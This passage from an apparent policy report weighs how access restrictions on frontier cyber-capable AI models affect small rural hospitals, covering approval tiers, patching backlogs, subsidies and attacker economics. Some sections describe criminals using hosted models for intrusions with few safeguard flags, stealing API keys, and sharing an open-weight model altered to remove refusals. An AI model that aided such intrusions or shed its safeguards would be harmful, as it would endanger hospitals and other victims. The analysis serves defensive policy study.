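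OpenAI is stricter. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak approval, so providers have to join a separate partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Most are very large, although Sophos sells to smaller businesses and SpecterOps is a specialist. Access to the models stays with the partner. A local IT company can fill in an interest form, but this does not guarantee inclusion, access or a timeline, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*.

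Both companies have good reason to check providers more carefully. A provider has access to many networks, and a criminal posing as one could claim any victim as a client. A developer cannot easily tell whether a clinic really hired the firm that says it is testing the clinic's systems.

The rules favor hospitals that hire large providers. If a hospital's provider has no approval, the hospital's own Defense Access may not help much during an intrusion, because the people doing the work are not its employees. A hospital can ask whether a provider has approval before signing a contract, but few small hospitals are likely to know to ask.

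Specialist firms can pass the checks. Escape, which sells AI-powered security testing, announced that it had joined both companies' programs within one month. This is only one example, and Escape's business is the kind of work the programs cover. Joining does not by itself permit a firm to work for clients.

### The case that the lower gates are low

The requirements for Defense Access do not appear to exclude weaker organizations, such as a small hospital. The hospital would need a paid plan, ordinary business details, multi-factor authentication and a description of its work, but no certificates, references or annual report. Anthropic aims to answer in two days and lets rejected applicants try again after seven. Applicants for a higher tier receive any lower tier they qualify for while they wait.

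The tier also permits the tasks that matter most to such a hospital, including incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic says most critical infrastructure operators don't need a higher tier. On the Pro plan, which is for individuals, Mythos costs extra but Opus and Sonnet do not.

Public bodies in the United States have an even easier route into OpenAI's program. In September, OpenAI promised Blue access at half the usual price to every verified government entity, including local and tribal governments (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). A county-owned hospital might well qualify. OpenAI also subsidizes access for some other organizations with few resources, but it doesn't guarantee applicants funding or a place (*Apply for Daybreak access credits*).

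Applying seems worth the effort even for an organization that will rarely use the access. Suppose the application and a year's upkeep took ten hours of staff time. Reading a log like Hugging Face's by hand would take about 293 hours. If access saved all that time, applying would on average save more time than it took, as long as the yearly chance of needing access was above about 3.4%. The true threshold is probably higher, because a model might answer without special access or refuse even with it. Faster recovery would lower the threshold, since every day offline is expensive for a hospital.

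These figures hold only if the hospital applies before it needs help. A two-day review would have taken about as long as the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted. Both companies mention their programs when they block a request, but by then the intruder may already be inside the network. A bank whose analysts are refused every week learns about the programs before an attack, while a hospital that sends only a few such requests a year may first hear of them during one.

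The strongest objection to the lower tiers is therefore about whether hospitals know of them and get approved in time, more than about the conditions themselves. Developers could remove much of this difficulty by approving hospitals in advance, as OpenAI now does for US government bodies. Hospital associations could also press developers to do this, or help their members fill in the form.

### Setting up access and keeping it

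Approval does not always turn on access. On OpenAI's organization accounts, every Daybreak control is off by default. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, which can take 10 to 15 minutes to take effect, and people who sign in to OpenAI's coding tool with ChatGPT must turn it on again themselves. Anthropic's Enterprise customers have to create a custom role. A bank tests such settings in advance, but in a two-person team the administrator may be asleep or on vacation when the other person needs the model.

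Some people have lost access they had properly obtained. OpenAI admits that it made a technical error in verification, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked those people to reapply, without promising to readmit them. On OpenAI's forum, one user described losing Blue access a day after receiving it (*Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*). Another failed the identity check although OpenAI's system had listed the account's plan as eligible (*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*).

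Forum posts come mostly from people with problems, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. But anyone affected has few remedies, because OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Individuals can contact support only through a form, while large customers can call an account team.

The security key can also lock individuals out. Someone who has lost every registered key and device must use a recovery code and then wait 48 hours. Without the code, they may lose the account permanently. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* adds that physical keys can interfere with automation, because a person may have to authenticate by hand before a program can use the model. A small team's automatic overnight check could stop without anyone noticing until morning. These problems mostly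 affect people who apply as individuals, so a hospital would do better to apply as an organization, even if only one person there will use the model.

### Approvals so far

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. It listed cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement among them, but gave no breakdown by size. One company can have several workspaces, so the number of separate organizations may be well below 2,000.

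Even the full figure is small. The nearly 1,400 critical access hospitals would have made up about 70% of it if all had joined. Small organizations, including clinics, school districts, town governments and water utilities, far outnumber the places OpenAI had approved by then. The offer to government bodies came a week after this count and may have changed the mix considerably.

A low total could mean that small organizations don't know about the programs, see no need for them, give up partway through applying, or apply and fail. These causes would need different remedies, and a count of members doesn't show which ones apply. OpenAI and Anthropic could clarify much of this by publishing how many organizations of each size started an application, finished it and received access, and how long each group waited. The companies should have most of the data, since both already ask applicants who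 they are and OpenAI also reviews applicants' security capabilities.

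## Whether protection reaches organizations that have no access

A hospital with no access to a restricted model can still benefit if the companies that make its software have access. Small organizations write almost none of the software they run. When a browser maker uses a powerful model to find and repair a flaw, every hospital that uses the browser gets the repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, argues that so many organizations rely on software from the program's first members that repairs to it reduce the risk for billions of people.

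Organizations with no access to a model can still benefit when a software maker uses it. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Firefox normally updates itself, so a 25-bed hospital using it only had to restart the browser to get these fixes.

However, this is a better argument for giving the model to Mozilla than for withholding it from others. Mozilla could have made the same repairs even if everyone had had Mythos. Withholding the model mainly gives defenders more time. In August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter warning that little time is left, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). A hospital benefits only if it is running the repaired software before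 attackers have a comparable model.

Whether that happens depends largely on who installs the repair. The table shows the usual arrangements.

| Software | Who installs the repair | Likely result at a small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted services, such as online email | The supplier | Protection without any work by staff |
| Browsers and laptops | The program itself, after a restart | Protection within days, if people restart |
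| Servers the hospital runs | The hospital's IT staff | A wait until someone has time |
| Scanners, pumps and other medical devices | The hospital or manufacturer, once the manufacturer approves an update | A wait of months, or no repair |

### One flaw on its way to a hospital

One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a code library that other companies build into their products to encrypt connections. Billions of devices use it. When a device connects to a server, it checks the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. Mythos wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and pose as, for example, a bank's website. Anthropic reported the flaw, and wolfSSL's developers patched it.

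Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps use wolfSSL to check that they are connected to the hospital's own server. An intruder on the network could impersonate that server with a forged certificate. The new version of wolfSSL doesn't protect a pump that still contains the old one, so the pump's manufacturer has to produce its own update.

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes the stages of this work. Silvanovich is a researcher at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The software's maker first confirms the report and assigns it to a developer, who writes the patch. The maker then tests the patch, and sometimes a business partner must review it too. Finally, the patch has to reach users' machines, which may need a restart before it takes effect. wolfSSL's developers went through most of these stages, and the pump manufacturer then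 has to repeat them.

The repair can stall at several points. The manufacturer may not know which of its products contain wolfSSL, or may have stopped supporting that model of pump. Testing will take longer than it would for a browser, because a faulty update could interrupt a patient's medication. Once the update exists, the hospital has to hear about it and take each pump out of use to install it. Updating 60 pumps at half an hour each takes 30 hours, which is most of a week for one of the hospital's two IT staff.

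Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the software's developers release a fix. Its public dashboard warns that this does not guarantee wide installation.

### How many flaws makers have fixed

Glasswing's members found flaws far faster than anyone expected to repair them. By late May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, a figure CyberScoop repeated when the program expanded in June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from the program between April and July, plus 5,500 that Anthropic found in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical. Anthropic surveyed only some of the members and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

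There is no public figure for the share of flaws in their own software that the members have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's public record. This is unfortunate, because a small hospital probably depends more on Microsoft's products than on any open-source project it knows of.

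Patching shows some signs of progress. By May, one release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Companies using Anthropic's code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they moved this quickly because they were repairing their own code, whereas most open-source projects rely on volunteers.

Progress on open-source software is easier to follow. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones. The table compares them.

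| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the reports are recent and 3,225 of them went to maintainers without an independent check, so some will turn out to be mistaken or trivial. Serious flaws are patched faster once someone starts on them. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical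 flaw at two weeks, though maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings, and counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. On the dashboard, patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period, so 15 fixes in two months is almost certainly too low. VulnCheck has also traced 442 published CVE entries to Anthropic, which fits the dashboard better than the ledger. But Anthropic has not explained the difference, and an outsider cannot check all 629 patches.

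The criticism of Claude's severity ratings is more convincing. In Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a VulnCheck researcher compared ratings for open-source flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A count of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings could therefore be about 1.8 times as high as one based on the maintainers' ratings.

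Flaws also go unreported for a long time. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. They had reported only 1,862 to maintainers, partly because writing a careful report takes time. Meanwhile, other people can find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could have found them just as easily.

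Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free regular scans for projects. The reports arrive faster because no human reviews them first, so the maintainers have to check them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports by November and confirmed six as minor.

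The scans also favor projects that are already in good shape. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as built for projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. An important library maintained by one exhausted volunteer would be a poor candidate, even though hospitals may unknowingly depend on it. Such a project needs people to write patches. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells open-source software to businesses, writes some patches itself. Its Lightwell project has fixed 400 open-source flaws, and all its customers can now use the project's clearinghouse, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

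### From the patch to the attack

Once a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Machines without the patch are then easier to attack than before its release. By convention, whoever found the flaw waits about 45 days after the release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch.

Many organizations are slow to install patches. Verizon's 2024 breach report estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, and that scanning for such flaws typically began within five days of publication. Small hospitals are probably slower than average, since fewer than half of the rural hospitals Microsoft assessed met its standard for scanning and timely patching. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released a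 patch for the flaw it used, and it disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England.

AI makes this gap more dangerous. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting a flaw. If an attacker needs one day to write an exploit, a hospital that installs updates once a month could be open to attack for up to 29 days. The hospital will also have more updates to install, because its suppliers are finding more flaws. Microsoft told customers to expect larger batches of patches "for some time". Glasswing therefore protects the hospital's self-updating software but adds work for the people who maintain its other systems.

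So far attackers seem to have used very few of the 442 flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of two, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the count would also be low if the program had worked and software makers had fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws in any case, so the count supports neither view strongly.

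Some hospital devices will never receive a patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business or ended support. A published fix only adds risk for these devices, though the hospital can put them on a separate network or replace them. A White House fact sheet (2024) announces UPGRADE, a research program of more than $50 million to create tools that help hospital IT teams defend their systems, but it gives no results.

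Anthropic's progress report recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs.

### Products built on restricted models

A company can also build a restricted model into a product and give customers only the results. Anthropic considers this less risky than direct access, and in August 2026 it announced two versions of the arrangement.

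The first is Claude Security, which scans a company's source code with Claude Mythos 5. An administrator turns it on, and a user chooses which code to scan. The product lists each flaw with its type, severity, a confidence level, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch, which is sensible because The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. The customer therefore needs someone who can read code.

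In August, Claude Security was in public beta and available only to customers on Claude Enterprise plans, who pay for the amount of text the model processes, with no separate fee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* had reported at the product's launch that access for Team and Max customers was "coming soon", but the August announcement offered the Mythos scans only to Enterprise customers.

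A cheaper plan would make little difference to a rural hospital, which has almost no source code of its own to scan. The companies that write its billing or laboratory software could use the product, but some may be too small for an Enterprise plan. If so, the restriction affects the hospital through a supplier it has no influence over.

The second version would suit the hospital better. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside the products that hospitals and utilities already use to sort alerts and respond to intrusions. The hospital could then have the model examine an attacker's script without applying for access. The security company would handle the access rules and testing once for all its customers.

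Anthropic described this work as early, and the August announcement listed no products or prices. The hospital would have to buy the right product before an intrusion, and many small hospitals do not buy monitoring. Someone would also have to act on the result, which might not happen until morning at a hospital with no night cover.

### Credits, grants and Project Lifeline 250

AI companies also subsidize some organizations that could not otherwise pay. Anthropic's largest offer, the Defender Advantage Fund, will give $35 million in Claude credits to organizations that help secure open-source software. Recipients can use the credits to patch flaws in popular projects, automate scanning and patching, or try designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic chose to begin with a few large pilot grants, so most projects will have to wait.

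This money could eventually help a hospital through its suppliers, as Glasswing could. But the dashboard suggests that open-source projects are short of people to check reports and write patches, and credits cannot pay volunteers' wages. Credits help only to the extent that the model can do this work, which is presumably why automation is one of the fund's aims.

In June, Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026), which summarizes reporting by GovTech and StateScoop, says that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. They also receive weekly technical training and written procedures for finding and fixing flaws. The participants use publicly available models, so the program does not loosen any restrictions. The first group had started by mid-June, and California and Texas were among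 the early participants.

At $100,000 each, the money would cover 150 awards, and the United States has about 90,000 local governments. The program also suits a state agency that has written its own benefits software better than a town that buys all of its software. For a small town, the training may be more useful than the credits.

OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to defensive security work. If it divided them equally among the nearly 1,400 critical access hospitals, each would get about $7,100 in credits. That would cover many questions about logs and scripts, but hospitals could not use the credits to pay staff to ask them.

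The US government's Project Lifeline 250 offers rural hospitals people and equipment. Geller (2026) reports in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Department of Health and Human Services launched it in South Carolina on October 26, 2026. For six months, companies including Microsoft, Cisco, Trellix and Zscaler are to defend hospital networks, supply backup devices so that an attacked hospital can keep treating patients, and find and replace old equipment, all free of charge. Replacing equipment can remove devices that cannot be patched, which neither Glasswing nor the credits can do.

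The pilot is small. *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (Greenville Business Magazine, 2026) names a single hospital as the recipient of the free services, and the country has between 1,800 and 2,100 rural hospitals, according to The Record. The organizers also want to evaluate technologies for use nationwide (Muoio, 2026, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*), so the pilot's value may lie mostly in what they learn.

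It is too early for results. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*, reports that the cyber director's office has not said what will happen when the six months end. A replacement server would still protect the hospital afterward, but the hospital would lose a free monitoring service unless it found the money to keep it. Starks also reports that the office has so far announced partnerships only with Republican-led states.

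The Microsoft program behind the free security assessments has reached many more hospitals. It began in 2024 and also offers staff training and discounts. More than 550 rural hospitals, nearly a third of the total, had joined by March 2025, according to CyberExperts' *Rural Hospitals Strengthen Defenses with Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Lifeline*. Hospitals that joined may not have made the repairs their assessments recommended. Some of the original benefits were temporary, such as a free year of a security suite for larger rural hospitals.

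The table compares these offers with the need.

| Program | What it provides | Scale compared with need |
|---|---|---|
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits for open-source security | About $51,000 for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws |
| Anthropic's program for governments | Up to $15 million in credits, plus training | 150 full awards for about 90,000 local governments |
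| OpenAI's credits | $10 million | About $7,100 for each critical access hospital, if they received all of it |
| Project Lifeline 250 | Six months of free services and equipment | One named hospital out of 1,800 to 2,100 |
| Microsoft's rural hospital program | Assessments, training and discounts | More than 550 hospitals by March 2025 |

The three sets of credits have a combined face value of $60 million, though they cost the AI companies less than that to give. Burchfield and colleagues estimate that the most urgent repairs would cost $30,000 to $40,000 per hospital, which comes to between $42 million and $56 million for all critical access hospitals. But rural hospitals mostly need someone to install the patches, and they cannot pay a contractor in credits.

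## What the restrictions take from attackers

Restrictions on AI models occasionally block help that small hospitals need, but they could still benefit those hospitals overall if they prevent even a few attacks. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, the restrictions hinder defenders without protecting anyone. The dispute over who bears the burden therefore depends largely on how much the restrictions hinder attackers.

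Restrictions can deny attackers help that no other model offers, which was Anthropic's aim in limiting access to Claude Mythos. They can also leave attackers with a weaker model, so that they have to do more of the work themselves, or delay them until other models catch up. The developer of a hosted model can also monitor its use, ban accounts that misuse it and warn the victims. Attackers who are refused sometimes get past the safeguards anyway.

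All of these effects shrink as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating gaps in its safeguards accounts for this by measuring what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw then would have helped an attacker a great deal, but the same answer would be no help now because every scanner detects it.

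### Attackers on hosted models

OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including those behind scams and influence operations as well as hacking. It found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one case involving accounts that probably belonged to Russian-speaking criminals, who wanted help building malware and tools for stealing passwords.

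In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders had sought help with malware, while only 6.5% had used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the sample may not be typical. They also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score, so an unskilled person with Claude could pose nearly as much risk as an expert.

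*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS obtained the hacker's working files. The hacker was careless enough to edit a résumé on the server used for the attacks, and often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The safeguards barely slowed this hacker, who is the kind of attacker they should stop most easily.

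Some of these attackers' victims had weak defenses. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes a campaign in which criminals used Anthropic's coding tool against at least 17 organizations, including some in healthcare and emergency services.

A developer sees only its own users, so its reports cannot show how many attackers use other models. Files that attackers leave exposed are less biased because they can reveal the use of any model. OALABS found evidence of hosted models in such files, and so did the security firm SOCRadar, on a server used by partners of the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) puts the number of targets in the SOCRadar case at about 62. The operators reached commercial models through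 OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Some of those models are open-weight, so the case does not show how much of the work went to models with strict safeguards.

Other leaked material suggests that some attackers use open-weight models. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) analyzes six months of internal chats from The Gentlemen, which accounted for about 10% of the ransomware victims named publicly in early 2026. Its members discussed Chinese models for coding and shared one altered to remove its refusals. One member suggested renting hardware and having an open-weight model sort through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Attackers evidently use both kinds of model, sometimes within the same criminal network.

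In many cases nobody can tell which model an attacker used. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a September 2026 ransomware attack on a group of British schools in which some commands seemed to come from a model that read each error and tried again. Baciu's team at the security company Bitdefender could not determine what the model was, where it ran, or whether a person was copying its answers by hand. This is a reason to doubt broader statistics such as the one in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, which relies on victims' reports in a survey by the security company Semperis. Most victims know less about their attackers than Bitdefender did.

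### What monitoring and bans achieve

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and several thefts by suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Anthropic banned accounts, strengthened its safeguards and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

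Many of these bans came after serious harm. A lone French-speaking activist had targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected with politics, and broken into at least 14 of them. The suspected ShinyHunters members took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Some of the breaches in the report lasted only two or three hours, so a ban that came afterward could not help those victims, though it may protect later targets.

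Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first case in which Google believes attackers used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Criminals planned to use the exploit widely against a popular administration tool. It would have let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step. Google told the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. But Google does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so this was a success for ordinary threat research rather than for model restrictions.

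Banned attackers can also switch to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who seemed to use several models at once, for whom losing one account is an inconvenience. Police takedowns of criminal services have had a similar effect. Uren notes that several malware services returned within three to six months, and that one, Rhadamanthys, gained customers when police disrupted its competitors. Criminals still had to spend time rebuilding their methods after each takedown, and some began to distrust one another. Bans on AI accounts probably disrupt attackers in similar ways but less severely, since opening a new account is easier than rebuilding a malware service.

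Attackers want hosted models enough to steal access to them. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on API keys taken from Anthropic's customers. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that advertised its own AI, ran on commercial models. Stolen access is free and hides the thief's identity, which would make it attractive even if open-weight models were just as good. Those advantages make it harder to explain the attempt to reach an unreleased model, because that criminal already had stolen keys for the released ones.

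The best evidence that strict safeguards work is that Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. All the hacking in its report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. However, Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and attackers may have misused it without Anthropic noticing. Or they may not have needed it because the older models were good enough. In that case, the strict safeguards would have kept attackers away from Fable but protected few victims.

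### The open-weight lag

Restrictions on hosted models can keep an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model offers it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated this delay in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months.

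The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding or exploiting a particular flaw, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

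The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it resembles a rural hospital's network at night more closely than a bank's. Even then, GLM-5.2 usually could not finish the attack alone, so in the summer of 2026 an attacker using it still needed some skill. An attacker with that skill would find the model useful and would meet few refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, which also judged it to be only a few months behind hosted models.

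A lag of a few months matters because the models improve so quickly. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, based on the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best hosted model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

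Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026. If the gap had stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open-weight developers may take longer to reproduce. *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a June 2026 statement from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, nevertheless tells organizations to expect the change soon: "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reports that the agencies expect advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year despite the companies' restrictions.

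Restricting a model to vetted users may also lengthen the lag by slowing the model's open-weight rivals. The NSA and other US agencies warned in September about the copying of American models, which is harder when only vetted users can query them. The protection is not complete, since Anthropic found one case of such copying that involved its Fable or Mythos models.

### Saxe's argument for wider access

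The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions make everyone less safe. Saxe thinks it matters most who adopts the new abilities fastest, and that defenders have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Defenders also have more to gain, Saxe argues, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organization without AI.

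Saxe expects serious attackers to avoid hosted models, because dedicated teams monitor users and can cut off their access. Attackers can instead take an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the hosted ones, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. If so, restricting hosted models would take little from attackers but a lot from defenders. Saxe would make capable hosted models widely available, monitor them, detect abuse and respond to it quickly. Saxe also thinks American companies should release stronger open-weight models, because Saxe considers dependence on Chinese ones a greater danger than the help the American models would give attackers.

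The AI companies' first reply is that even a short delay has value. AISI describes the open-weight lag as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best models can act before attackers have similar ones. Defenders can use that time mainly to patch flaws early, though many of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported will probably still be unpatched when the lag ends.

They can also reply that many attackers do use hosted models. Saxe wrote only that attackers were unlikely to rely on them heavily, which may well be true of the most capable groups. But OALABS's careless hacker relied on them for 14 breaches, and Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using Claude throughout its operations. Attackers without much skill would also have the most trouble setting up a large open-weight model, just as a small hospital would. Uren disagrees and thinks the same hacker could now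 do as well with Qwen 3.6, a smaller open-weight model that runs locally. If so, restrictions on hosted models no longer stop routine attacks and keep only the newest and most difficult abilities from attackers.

Saxe and the companies would both keep monitoring, which already protects people if it is the reason attackers avoid hosted models. They disagree about whether classifier blocks and reserved models add enough protection to justify the burden on defenders. The two- and three-hour breaches suggest that blocks add some protection, because they can stop an attack before it begins, which a ban usually cannot do. But most of the defensive work blocked in this dispute concerns subjects that open-weight models already handle, so blocking it hinders a competent attacker very little.

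Saxe also relies on the observation that attackers have mostly used AI to speed up existing methods and have caused no sudden crisis. Anthropic agrees about the methods, reporting that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. This is less reassuring for a small hospital than for a bank. A hospital that has not turned on multi-factor authentication is vulnerable to stolen passwords, so cheaper and more frequent attacks put it in greater danger even though the method is old.

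Saxe's claim that defenders will adopt AI faster is also weakest for organizations below the security poverty line, which have been slow to adopt AI. Saxe wants defenders to use it on basic problems such as outdated software and missing multi-factor authentication, but restricted models already help with most of these.

### Attacks that are barely worth making

Even a modest increase in attackers' costs could protect small organizations, because attacks on them are often barely profitable. Suppose a ransomware group expects one in 20 attempts on a small hospital to succeed, and expects the hospital to pay $200,000 when one does. Each attempt is then worth $10,000 on average. The table uses invented costs to show when the group would attack.

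| What the attacker can use | Cost of an attempt | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| The best hosted model, without restrictions | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| An open-weight model a few months behind | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Only a much weaker model | $12,000 | −$2,000 |

At the same odds, an attempt on a large company that would pay $5 million is worth $250,000, so the group would attack it at any of these costs. The restriction changes only whether the group attacks the hospital. This is the best argument that restrictions protect weaker targets, and Anthropic describes the same economics when it says that AI "makes previously marginal targets viable".

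The third row shows the weakness of the argument. A restriction cannot raise an attacker's costs above the cost of using the best substitute, which is cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Most of an attacker's expense is likely to be labor, so the restriction protects the hospital only if the weaker model leaves too much work for the attempt to be worthwhile. That was probably true of many attackers in 2025, but it is true of fewer with each new open-weight model.

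The hospital's own defenses also affect whether an attack is profitable. If turning on multi-factor authentication cut the attackers' odds from one in 20 to one in 100, an attempt would be worth $2,000 on average, and they would make no profit even with the best unrestricted model. The effect of basic repairs would last after the next open-weight model appeared.

### Displacement and the Lojack study

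When one target becomes harder to attack, a criminal may choose another. Economists distinguish between precautions that criminals can see and those they can't. A thief who sees a lock on one car's steering wheel can take the next car, so the lock protects its owner partly by shifting the risk to a neighbor. If some cars carry a hidden device and the thief can't tell which, every car becomes riskier to steal, including those without one.

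In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police track it after a theft. Nothing on the car reveals the device, so it does not make that particular car less likely to be stolen, and any fall in thefts benefits car owners in general. They found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. They estimated that owners who bought it received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so people bought far less of it than would have been best for everyone.

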